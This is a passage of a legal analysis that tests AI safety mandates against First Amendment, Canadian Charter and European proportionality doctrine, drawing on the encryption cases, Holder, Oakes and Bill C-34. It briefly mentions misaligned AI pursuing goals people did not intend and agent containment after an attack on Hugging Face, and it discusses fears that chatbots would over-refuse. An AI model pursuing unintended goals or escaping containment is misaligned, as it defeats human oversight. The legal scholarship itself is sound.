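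The developer has a strong reply based on Ashcroft, where the government's case was weaker because COPA did not cover foreign websites. A state's mandate doesn't cover foreign models either. If foreign developers catch up, the values in all four rows of the table fall to zero, and the mandate would burden American speech without keeping the capability from anyone.

How soon this might happen depends on how far behind foreign models are. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI for the federal government, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to the National Law Review. In July it found GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a major coding leaderboard that month, but this is weaker evidence because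 a model can write excellent code and still be poor at virology. All these results predate the American models released that autumn, so the gap may have changed.

A lead of six to eight months means a release ban would delay access to a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it. A state should therefore defend the ban as a way to gain time, and show how hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers could use it. The argument about foreign models is much weaker against a duty to isolate agents during tests, because an accident can happen at an American laboratory regardless of what Chinese models can do.

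Even against a release ban, the argument only weakens the mandate, without making export controls a better measure. Unlike the filters in Ashcroft, chip and weight controls don't block foreign material, so an American can still download a Chinese model. A developer making this argument would do better to propose DNA screening.

Commentators also disagree about whether chip controls slow foreign developers much. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, more self-sufficient models, and that the gap narrowed. They point out that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. But traffic depends heavily on price, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. An essay in Just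 Security argues more moderately that export controls may delay foreign developers but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A court would need an estimate of the delay, and there is little evidence on which to base one.

### The encryption cases

A company that sells a chip isn't expressing anything, so chip controls burden less speech than almost any rule about models. Weight controls, by contrast, restrict a developer's ability to share its model. Courts considered a similar restriction in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

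Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper describing it. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share either. A district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed about the code, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the safeguards required by Freedman. But the panel's opinion is not binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the case was reheard.

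Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same rules by asking to export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which printed encryption source code, and a disk containing the same code. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. In 1996 a trial judge upheld this decision under O'Brien, reasoning that the government was concerned with what the disk could do in a computer, not the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back without settling the First Amendment question.

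Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer do something. It sent the case back because the export rules had changed.

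Of the three cases, *Junger* is the most useful to a developer today, because its appellate ruling still stands. It would require the government to justify a restriction on code, but it did not decide whether the encryption rules were valid. All three cases concerned code that people had written and could read. Whether the same reasoning covers model weights depends on the dispute between Salib and Paradis. The comparison with Karn's book is also weak, because a model with a trillion weights would fill a billion pages at 1,000 numbers per page.

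### Published weights

The export rules generally exempt technology and software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the AI Diffusion Rule applied this exemption to model weights, so the rule did not cover models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

This makes weight controls an awkward alternative to a ban on dangerous open releases, because they either miss open releases or restrict them about as much as a domestic licensing requirement would. If the exemption stays, a company needs a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them online for anyone to download. If BIS removes the exemption, posting weights online requires a licence because foreigners can download them, so Americans have to wait for them too.

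An export control could restrict less speech when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could check who its users are and block only foreigners abroad. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American developers and users might still object to losing a foreign audience, but most conversations inside the country would continue.

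In practice, the June 2026 order cut off Americans and foreigners alike, whereas SB 53 has never required a company to switch off a model. Kahn reports that the letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern. Unlike a film censor under Freedman, the Commerce Department did not have to go to court to justify the restriction. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

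Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A developer who proposes weight controls as a less restrictive alternative should propose a version with these protections rather than rely on the June order, which is a poor example of one.

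### Alternatives open only to another government

States also have no power to adopt export controls. Those that try to make their own foreign policy usually lose in court. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A California rule on which countries may receive AI chips would be even more likely to be struck down, because the federal Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already regulates those exports.

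Like Playboy and Ashcroft, McCullen doesn't settle whether a state law can fail because a different government had a less restrictive alternative. The alternatives Chief Justice Roberts listed in McCullen were available to Massachusetts or its cities.

The wording of the opinions favours the state. Justice Kennedy wrote in United States v. Playboy that if a less restrictive alternative would work, "the legislature must use that alternative". A legislature can't use a power it doesn't have. In McCullen, Chief Justice Roberts faulted Massachusetts for neglecting tools "readily available to it". He suggested that the state copy the federal law on clinic access, not that it leave the problem to federal prosecutors.

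A developer would cite Ashcroft, where the U.S. Supreme Court treated filters as an available alternative because Congress could encourage their use. California could likewise encourage Congress to control weights, but only by asking, since it has no incentives to offer.

The developer argues more persuasively from principle that a speaker who loses an audience is just as badly off whether a state or Congress caused the loss, and that the First Amendment shouldn't protect people less because the Constitution divides power between governments. But Congress can nearly always do something more, such as spending money or negotiating a treaty. If every unused federal power counted as a less restrictive alternative, a state law could hardly ever pass strict scrutiny, even when Congress had no intention of acting.

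A sensible compromise would be to count existing federal controls and ignore those that Congress or BIS might adopt. Brown offers some support, because the Court gave weight to an industry rating system that California did not run and that a federal agency had tested. A state would then have to account for the chip controls in force since November 2026, including any evidence that they have slowed foreign developers, but not for a control on model weights that BIS has abolished.

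The state should still include evidence about export controls in its record in case a court disagrees. It could show how many serious misuse attempts come from inside the country, and which past accidents an export licence would not have prevented. It could also point to the duty to protect unreleased weights from theft, its nearest equivalent to a weight control, which keeps weights from foreign spies without restricting any customer.

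If Congress passed its own safety mandate, strict scrutiny would require the federal government to compare that mandate with export controls. The government could not object that only someone else can adopt export controls, but it could still argue that they do not stop an American attacker or an accident in an American laboratory.

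## Irreversible harm and the demand to try milder measures first

A developer who proposes prosecution, liability or disclosure may also argue that the state should have tried that measure before passing a stricter law. This demands more than proof that the milder measure would fail, which a legislature can draw from tests, expert evidence or the experience of other states. The state would have to rely on the milder measure for a time, and if the danger is a mass-casualty attack, an attack may be the first clear sign that the measure has failed.

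### What the cases demand

Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that a milder measure would be less effective, but the Supreme Court has not required it to try the measure first. In Playboy, the government had to prove that a publicity campaign would fail, but it did not have to run one.

Trying a milder measure first may not be enough either. In Playboy, the government had 14 months' experience of blocking on request and still lost, because the low demand for blocking had more than one explanation.

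McCullen comes closer to requiring governments to try milder measures first, since Chief Justice Roberts faulted Massachusetts for not seriously using the tools it had. Appeals courts have differed on what the decision requires. In Reynolds v. Middleton (2015), which concerned a Virginia county's ban on soliciting in roads and on medians, the Fourth Circuit wrote that the county had to prove it had actually tried other methods. In Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh (2016), the Third Circuit also accepted proof that a government had closely examined milder measures and ruled them out for good reason.

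The Third Circuit's reading seems better. It would be odd for intermediate scrutiny to require a legislature to try milder measures first when strict scrutiny does not. It is also the only reading that lets a legislature act in time against a harm that may happen only once.

### Three laws that survived

The Supreme Court has rarely upheld a speech restriction under strict scrutiny. In the three best-known cases where it did, it did not require the government to try the challengers' alternative on its own first.

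In *Burson v. Freeman*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Tennessee's supreme court had considered the state's laws against intimidating voters a less restrictive alternative. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, disagreed. He reasoned that those laws catch only "the most blatant and specific attempts" to interfere, and that subtler interference may drive a voter away "before remedial action can be taken". He also considered holding the election again a poor remedy, because fewer people would vote.

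Blackmun also refused to make Tennessee prove that exactly 100 feet was necessary, because that would force the state's political system to "sustain some level of damage" before the legislature could act. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that legislatures may respond "with foresight rather than reactively". This passage is among the most useful for a state defending an AI safety law.

But Blackmun required that the response be reasonable and not significantly restrict protected rights, which suits a reporting duty much better than a release ban. A footnote confines the lighter burden of proof to cases where speech threatens to interfere with the act of voting itself. He could also rely on a century of history, and no AI law has a comparable record. Open voting had led to bribery and intimidation, and all 50 states had since restricted access to the area around the polls.

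Justice Stevens answered in dissent (reproduced by FindLaw) that a long tradition does not prove necessity. Tennessee's only witness had given no reason for banning campaigning outside the building. Some states kept order with zones of 50 feet or less, and courts that had heard evidence about other states' zones had found those zones unnecessary. A developer could argue similarly by comparing states that have an AI mandate with states that don't.

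Blackmun answered the argument for a smaller zone by saying that 25 feet instead of 100 was a difference of degree, not a different kind of measure. A state could use the same reasoning to defend a numerical threshold against a developer who wants a law to start at 10^27 training operations instead of 10^26.

In the Supreme Court case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the challengers wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The government had designated the PKK a terrorist organisation, and federal law makes it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The challengers argued that the government did not need to ban speech that advanced only lawful activities. They wanted the courts to apply the law to speech only if the speaker intended to further terrorism.

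Roberts, writing for six justices, treated this as a factual dispute about whether terrorist groups keep their peaceful and violent work separate. Congress had found that any contribution to such a group facilitates its crimes, and a State Department official agreed in an affidavit. Roberts suggested that training the PKK in peaceful negotiation might help it gain time to prepare new attacks.

Congress had also repealed an exception for humanitarian assistance. Roberts took the repeal as evidence that Congress had considered the milder approach and rejected it. He did not ask whether the exception had failed in practice or go through possible alternatives one by one, as he later did in McCullen.

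*Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) reached the Supreme Court after the state bar disciplined Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for judge, for signing a letter that asked voters for donations. She proposed two milder ways to protect public confidence in the courts: judges could withdraw from cases involving their donors, and the state could limit donations. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, rejected both. He reasoned that automatic withdrawal would leave many courts unable to function and that Florida already had donation limits. The Court had never held that such limits stopped a state from adding other measures.

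That last point is hard to reconcile with Ashcroft, where the majority refused to ask how much protection COPA added beyond what filters provided. Still, the point gives a state an argument for counting the 10 extra attacks in the earlier release-ban example, even under strict scrutiny.

A state should not rely too heavily on *Williams-Yulee*, though. Roberts accepted thin evidence because public confidence in judges does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record", whereas researchers can test whether a model helps with a weapon. The burden on speech was also small, since candidates could say almost anything except "please give me money". Justice Scalia accused the majority of not applying traditional strict scrutiny, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*. A critic in SCOTUSblog's *Symposium* called the majority's approach a "strange brand of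 strict scrutiny".

The part of the Williams-Yulee opinion that adopted strict scrutiny had only four votes, as did Blackmun's opinion in Burson. This probably explains why Justice Thomas, writing in Paxton, counted Holder as the only First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law survived strict scrutiny.

### How far Holder reaches

Roberts described the law in Holder as a "preventive measure" against aid that makes attacks more likely. He wrote that the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence" in that setting. A state would want to make the same argument about engineered pandemics.

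But a state could not count on the same deference. That deference covers only facts that courts are badly placed to judge, not the meaning of the First Amendment. Roberts also wrote that the Supreme Court was not suggesting that the government could restrict independent speech, even if it helped terrorists, or extend the ban to domestic groups. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist organisation. The closest AI equivalent to Holder would be a federal rule against giving designated groups access to a model.

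A state could still borrow the statute's distinction between teaching a "specific skill", which it forbids, and sharing general knowledge, which it allows. SB 53 makes a similar distinction by excluding information people can already find elsewhere.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sotomayor, thought the government's arguments in Holder were too "general and speculative". There is always some risk that a student will misuse a lesson. He warned that if speculation about misuse were enough, the government could forbid the teaching of any subject whenever it cited national security. He would have allowed punishment for this kind of speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism. A speaker who was aware of a significant likelihood that it would help would count as knowing.

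Most developers would avoid liability under Breyer's rule, because they don't know which users plan an attack. A developer whose own tests showed that its model reliably helped amateurs make a pathogen would face a greater risk of liability. Breyer also distinguished political teaching from money, food and computer training, which a group can more easily divert to violence. Weapons instructions are more like the second category. His dissent is therefore a bigger problem for a state with little evidence than for preventive laws in general.

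### The case for acting first

The law professor Cass Sunstein defends early action in "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006). He argues that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Where catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. People tend to undervalue very large but unlikely losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later. Sunstein rejects broader versions of the precautionary principle, a form of which appears in European law, because precautions create risks too.

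Mark and Scher apply similar reasoning to AI. Governments have usually acted after disasters, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher think acting after a disaster may be too late for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend. Salib adds that laws narrowed to survive the strictest constitutional tests would provide much less safety.

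The Supreme Court once had a formula for such cases. In Dennis v. United States (1951), eleven leaders of the Communist Party appealed their convictions for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted appeals court judge Learned Hand's test, under which courts ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid it. The Court upheld the convictions, and Vinson reasoned that the government need not wait until a revolt is about to begin.

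Under the formula, a court that counted only deaths would give a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people the same weight as the certain loss of 1,000 lives. The court could still consider less restrictive alternatives, because the formula allows only necessary restrictions.

### Why courts distrust that argument

After Dennis, federal prosecutors charged more than 100 other Communist Party members. Heins (2013) writes in *The Supreme Court and Political Speech in the 21st Century* that the Court did virtually nothing to restrain the era's loyalty investigations and purges until the late 1950s. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in Dennis, had called American communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" whom hardly anyone followed. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Court adopted a much stricter test, under which a state may punish people for advocating crime only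 if their speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

The history is a serious warning, but it concerns political advocacy. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that the government should normally wait when there is time for other people to answer a dangerous idea. This reason for waiting is much weaker for technical instructions, because nobody can refute a working recipe for a nerve agent.

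The formula also sets no minimum probability, which makes it too easy to win a case by claiming catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths equals 100 expected deaths, and nobody can check whether the true chance is one in a million or one in a billion. A developer could likewise claim that a delayed model might have cured a major disease. A court that used the formula today should therefore insist on evidence about the probability, such as a trial comparing what amateurs achieve with the model and with ordinary search tools.

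Restricting speech can also cause irreversible harm. In Elrod v. Burns (1976), three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, and courts often rely on this when they block a law early in a case. If a state holds back a model for two years, researchers may never learn what they would have discovered with it. Still, most users can start using the model once the restriction ends, while deaths from a pandemic cannot be reversed. That difference favours restricting the model first, provided the restriction really is temporary and there is evidence of the danger.

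### What two quiet years would show

Suppose a state thinks that a mild regime of disclosure and prosecution carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and that a strict regime with release controls would carry a 0.2% chance. (The figures in this example are invented.) A developer says the mild regime also carries a 0.2% chance, and asks the state to try it for two years.

If the developer is right, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 99.6% (0.998 squared). If the state is right, it is 99.0% (0.995 squared). Two years without a catastrophe favour the developer's figure by a factor of only about 1.006, so a judge who started at 50% would end up 50.15% confident that the developer was right. It would take about 230 such years for that judge to consider the developer's figure twice as likely as the state's.

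If the state is right, the trial also raises the chance of a catastrophe over the two years by about 0.6 percentage points. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage, the trial adds about $600 million in expected harm.

Near misses make the trial more informative. Suppose they occur independently, and there are either 100 or 1,000 for every catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Seen in two years | Whose figure this favours | By a factor of about |
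|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts them | Not known | Developer's | 1.006 |
| 100 | None | Developer's | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2 | State's | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 4 | Developer's | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | State's | More than 20 |

A near miss is useful evidence only if it has the same causes as the catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reveals a lot about how well companies contain their agents, but very little about whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Near misses also have to be reported. The incident reports that SB 53 requires would help, and so might lawsuits that seek punitive damages for near misses. Without such records, two years with no known near misses may only mean that nobody reported them.

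### When the milder measure should come first

Whether the state should wait depends on what it could lose, what the strict regime costs and how much it would learn from a trial. Suppose now that the state thinks the mild regime's risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.2%, and that the strict regime costs the public $100 million a year in lost uses of AI. The strict regime prevents $300 million in expected harm each year (0.3% of $100 billion) if the mild regime's risk is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.2%. Its average net benefit is therefore $50 million a year.

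The table shows each policy's expected net benefit over ten years, compared with keeping the mild regime throughout. "Then choose" means the state picks the better regime for the remaining eight years, using whatever it has learned.

| Damage from a catastrophe | What the state learns in two years | Strict for ten years | Mild for two years, then choose | Strict for two years, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
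| $100 billion | Nothing | $500 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | The true risk | $500 million | $800 million | $900 million |
| $1 trillion | The true risk | $14 billion | $11.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| $10 billion | Nothing | −$850 million | $0 | −$170 million |

Trying the mild regime first is better than a permanent strict law when the catastrophe would be relatively small, or when near misses will quickly reveal the true risk. It is worse when a trial would provide no information about the risk, and for a $1 trillion catastrophe it is worse even if the trial would fully reveal the risk.

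A temporary strict law does best in the second and third rows, but only if the state can learn how risky the mild regime is without adopting it. The state might learn this by watching another state that kept the mild regime, or by paying experts to test the weaker safeguards in a laboratory. If it can't, the temporary law does no better than a permanent one in those rows.

A court applying Ashcroft would ask whether the mild regime is less effective, rather than add up dollars in this way. But the example shows why a court should accept laboratory tests and near misses as proof, since years without serious harm provide almost no evidence about whether the mild regime works.

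### Sunset clauses and staged duties

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a strict law temporary and gives legislators a reason to gather new evidence, which would ease the problem of outdated evidence that arose in Ashcroft.

An expiry date does not make a law constitutional. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, expired in 1801. By then, prosecutors had used it to jail newspaper editors and a congressman, Matthew Lyon.

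Renewal can also become a formality. In Shelby County v. Holder (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had renewed in 2006, in part because the provision still relied on decades-old data. That case was about federal power over state elections, but a judge could raise the same objection to an AI law renewed on tests of obsolete models. A legislature could guard against this by requiring an independent report before each renewal. It should also avoid very short terms. The COPA litigation lasted ten years, so a law that expired every two years might lapse before an appeals court could rule on it.

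A state can stage its duties, starting with light requirements and adding heavier ones later. Illinois does this by date, and its framework and audit duties start later than the rest of its act. A state could instead tie each stage to evidence. Every large developer would report incidents, those whose models showed dangerous capabilities in testing would also need an audit, and the state would delay a release only if the model's safeguards also failed. If a developer challenged the delay, the state could use the test results to show why reports and audits were not enough for that model.

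The stages could also depend on how easily a developer can undo a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the state could allow that release at once and study what happens. Nobody can recall published weights, so the state might require a wait of, say, 90 days before publication. This is the kind of burden Sunstein recommends accepting to keep options open, because the developer can still publish after the wait. The wait should end early if a rival publishes comparable weights.

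Staged duties can also give developers a reason to report fewer incidents, if enough reports trigger a stricter rule. Anthropic's old pause commitment had the same problem. A state would do better to base the trigger mainly on tests run by outsiders.

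## Minimal impairment in Canada and Europe

Courts in Canada and Europe also compare a law that limits expression with less restrictive measures. Canadian courts do this at the minimal impairment step, where they ask whether the law limits a right no more than reasonably necessary. European courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. In both systems, judges apply the same basic test to every limit on expression, whether content-based or content-neutral, but vary how much they defer to the legislature.

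### The Oakes test

Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them. Courts decide whether a limit is justified using the test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. A federal law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it, unless they proved otherwise. Oakes argued that this violated the presumption of innocence.

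Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that once a claimant shows that a law limits a right, the government has to prove four things:

1. The law has a pressing and substantial goal.
2. The law is rationally connected to that goal.
3. It impairs the right as little as possible.
4. Its harmful effects are not out of proportion to what it achieves.

The drug law failed at the second step, because having a tiny amount of a drug does not suggest that someone is a dealer.

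The Court modified its "as little as possible" test within months, in R. v. Edwards Books, according to a summary from Simon Fraser University. In that case, which concerned Sunday closing, Dickson asked only whether Ontario had limited shopkeepers' religious freedom as little as was reasonably possible. The original wording sounds as strict as the American rule in Ashcroft.

A developer would probably reach this test more easily in Canada than in the United States. In Irwin Toy v. Quebec (1989), the Court held that the Charter protects almost any non-violent activity that conveys meaning. Salib's objection that no human is speaking through a model would still matter, but the user's interest in receiving information could also support a claim.

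### The tobacco study the government kept back

In 1988 Canada's Parliament banned nearly all tobacco advertising and required unattributed health warnings on packets. Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995).

Under Justice Beverley McLachlin's opinion, a court should not strike down a law that falls within a range of reasonable alternatives merely because a judge can think of a better one. The government also did not need scientific proof that advertising makes people smoke, since reason and logic could establish the link. But it had to explain why it had not chosen a significantly less intrusive and equally effective measure.

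She said Parliament could instead have banned only lifestyle advertising, which associates smoking with glamour or adventure, or only advertising aimed at children. It could also have let companies tell smokers about their brands. The government had not shown that a total ban would reduce smoking more than a partial one, or that unattributed warnings worked better than attributed ones, as the Global Health and Human Rights Database summarises.

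The government had apparently studied alternatives to a total ban before passing the law. It refused to disclose the study, along with about 500 other documents, claiming they were cabinet secrets. McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the study undercut the government's case.

A regulator that relies on secret tests of whether AI models can help make weapons may have good reasons not to publish a result showing how a model helps someone make a pathogen. But if it also withholds the result from the judge, the judge may assume that a milder safeguard performed well.

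Justice Gérard La Forest, dissenting, thought the majority had asked for too much. Smoking was killing tens of thousands of Canadians a year, experts disagreed about how to reduce it, and companies were advertising for profit. He would have let Parliament choose among policies supported by reasonable evidence. An AI regulator would quote him on scientific uncertainty, but he was writing about cigarette advertisements, and a frontier model's answers are far more varied and useful.

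Parliament replaced the law in 1997 with one that still banned lifestyle advertising and advertising that appealed to young people, but allowed companies to give adults information about their products. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new law in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2007), explaining that the government had lost the earlier case because it failed to show that less intrusive measures were unavailable.

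### Photographs on driving licences

Alberta began requiring a photograph on every driving licence in 2003. It put the photographs in a facial recognition database to stop people from getting a second licence under another name. The Hutterites of Wilson Colony, a farming community, believe the Bible forbids them to have their pictures taken. The province had previously exempted people with religious objections, and about 450 people held licences without photographs.

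In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the colony asked for driver's licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification. The Supreme Court of Canada refused by four to three. McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, wrote for the majority that an alternative counts only if it achieves the government's goal "in a real and substantial manner". Alberta wanted to minimise identity theft by having every driver's photograph in a database. Since any exemption would leave some drivers out, she found that no milder measure would meet the goal.

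Justice Rosalie Abella replied in dissent that more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and so were not in the database either. The old exemption had lasted 29 years, and the province had no evidence that it had caused harm. Her objection is strong, because leaving out a few hundred more people would hardly change what the database could do.

McLachlin qualified her reasoning by saying that the alternative need not achieve the goal to exactly the same degree as the law, and that a court should not accept a goal the government has defined so precisely that only its own law could meet it. It is hard to see how Alberta's goal of including every driver passed that test. An AI law meant to ensure "that no dangerous model is ever released" should fail it too.

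### The final balancing step

The fourth Oakes step adds a requirement that US strict scrutiny lacks. Even if no less restrictive alternative would achieve the goal, the government loses if the law does more harm than its benefits justify.

For years, the final balancing step rarely mattered in Canada. Weinrib (2010) writes that Canadian judges traditionally focused on minimal impairment, whereas Israel's Supreme Court gave the final step a critical role. In Hutterian Brethren, McLachlin drew on the work of Aharon Barak, the former president of the Israeli court. Ginn (2015) writes in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* that she gave the step "significant emphasis". She decided that Alberta's gain in security outweighed the burden on the colony, which could hire drivers.

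Her reason for separating the steps is sensible. At the minimal impairment step, courts take the government's goal as given and consider other ways of reaching it. They consider whether the goal justifies the limit on rights only at the last step.

In R. v. K.R.J. (2016), the Court's balancing led to different results for two parts of one law. Parliament had authorised new restrictions on contact with children and on internet use for people convicted of sexual offences against children, including people who had offended before the law existed. The Court would not apply the contact rule to these earlier offenders, because the government had little evidence of how much extra protection it gave. It allowed the internet rule, largely because technology had changed quickly and the old law had left a gap. An AI regulator could rely on the reasoning about the internet rule if it had evidence of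 a similar gap.

### Canada's bill on chatbots

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. An earlier online safety bill, C-63, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. C-34 went to the House of Commons heritage committee after passing second reading on October 29, as Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* reports.

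The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes what the bill would require of AI chatbot services:

- reducing the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, a term that covers seven categories, including terrorism and incitement to violence;
- interrupting a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to hurt himself or others, and directing him to human help;
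- reducing the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into staying, or encourages violence or suicide.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties with orders and fines. Its guidelines would specify when a service should warn the police that a user may be about to kill or seriously harm someone. The summary does not mention a weapons test before release. On frontier models, Canada has joined a French-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes that the declaration is not binding.

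C-34 would probably pass the first two Oakes steps. For the third, the government says that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). It also notes that services could choose how to reduce the risks. That flexibility makes the law less restrictive, but may also make companies overcautious. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* predicts that AI companies afraid of fines would make chatbots avoid unpopular views on immigration and gender identity. The Justice Centre (2026), another advocacy group, says the chatbot duties are vague and limit Charter rights without justification.

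The objection is much stronger against the duty to limit content that foments hatred than against the duty to interrupt a user who says he plans to kill someone, because lawyers often disagree about what foments hatred. A court could uphold one duty and strike down the other. The critics' prediction would also be more convincing with evidence, which researchers could gather by asking chatbots the same lawful questions before and after the duties began and counting the refusals.

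A chatbot company challenging the new duties could also cite the government's own remarks about criminal law to argue that the duties are unnecessary. After reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office answered that existing criminal law is "technology-neutral" and applies to tech companies like any others, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). But in the same statement, the office cited C-34 as part of the answer, and Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks prosecutors need both.

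Companies can't yet ask a court to strike down C-34 because it is not law, although the cabinet may ask the Supreme Court for an opinion at any time. The text may also change, since the responsible minister, Marc Miller, said on December 1 that he was open to reasonable amendments (Head Topics, *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*, 2026). Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. Until those regulations exist, nobody can say exactly how much expression the law would restrict.

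### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

Two documents protect expression in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on its interpretation.

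Under Article 10, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a listed aim such as public safety, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. Governments have a margin of appreciation, meaning some freedom to judge what their own societies need. The margin is usually narrow for political speech and wider for commercial speech.

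Article 52(1) of the EU Charter contains a similar test. A limit on a right must be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. The Court of Justice normally asks whether a measure is suitable, whether an equally suitable measure would be less onerous, and whether its disadvantages are out of proportion to its aims. The last question resembles the final Oakes step. Under Article 52(3), a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right gives at least as much protection.

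A developer could rely on the Strasbourg precedent Autronic v. Switzerland (1990). Swiss authorities had refused to let an electronics company receive a Soviet television satellite's signal for a demonstration. The court held that Article 10 protects the means of receiving information as well as its content. On that reasoning, a ban on releasing a model could interfere with expression even if nobody regards its weights as speech.

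### General rules and individual cases

In 2005 Animal Defenders International, a British campaign group, wanted to air a television advertisement showing a girl, and then a chimpanzee, chained in a cage. British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio to stop rich groups from buying influence over public debate. Animal Defenders argued that it was not rich and had no party allegiance, and that a narrower ban would be enough.

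In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the group by nine votes to eight. The majority held that a country may adopt a general rule that applies regardless of the facts of each case, even if it produces some hard cases. The central issue was whether the legislature had "acted within its margin of appreciation", not whether Britain could have adopted a less restrictive rule (O Fathaigh, 2013).

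To decide this, the judges considered how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, and the risks of relaxing it. Several expert bodies and parliamentary committees had studied the ban before Parliament voted. If officials had to judge each group separately, wealthy interests might hide behind campaign groups created for the purpose, and the decisions could be slow and arbitrary. The ban also left the group free to use newspapers, the internet and non-broadcast films.

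Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment controversial and notes that it departs from the court's earlier rulings on political advertising. The judgment's weakness is that a legislature can study a rule for a long time and still pass a bad one. Careful debate is evidence that a rule is necessary, but the government should still have to explain why a narrower rule would fail.

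The reasoning suits some AI rules well, such as a compute threshold, which will cover some harmless models but which a regulator can apply without first arguing about how dangerous each model is. The reasoning suits a ban on a particular release less well, because a developer with no other way to publish its weights loses more than Animal Defenders did.

### Acting under scientific uncertainty

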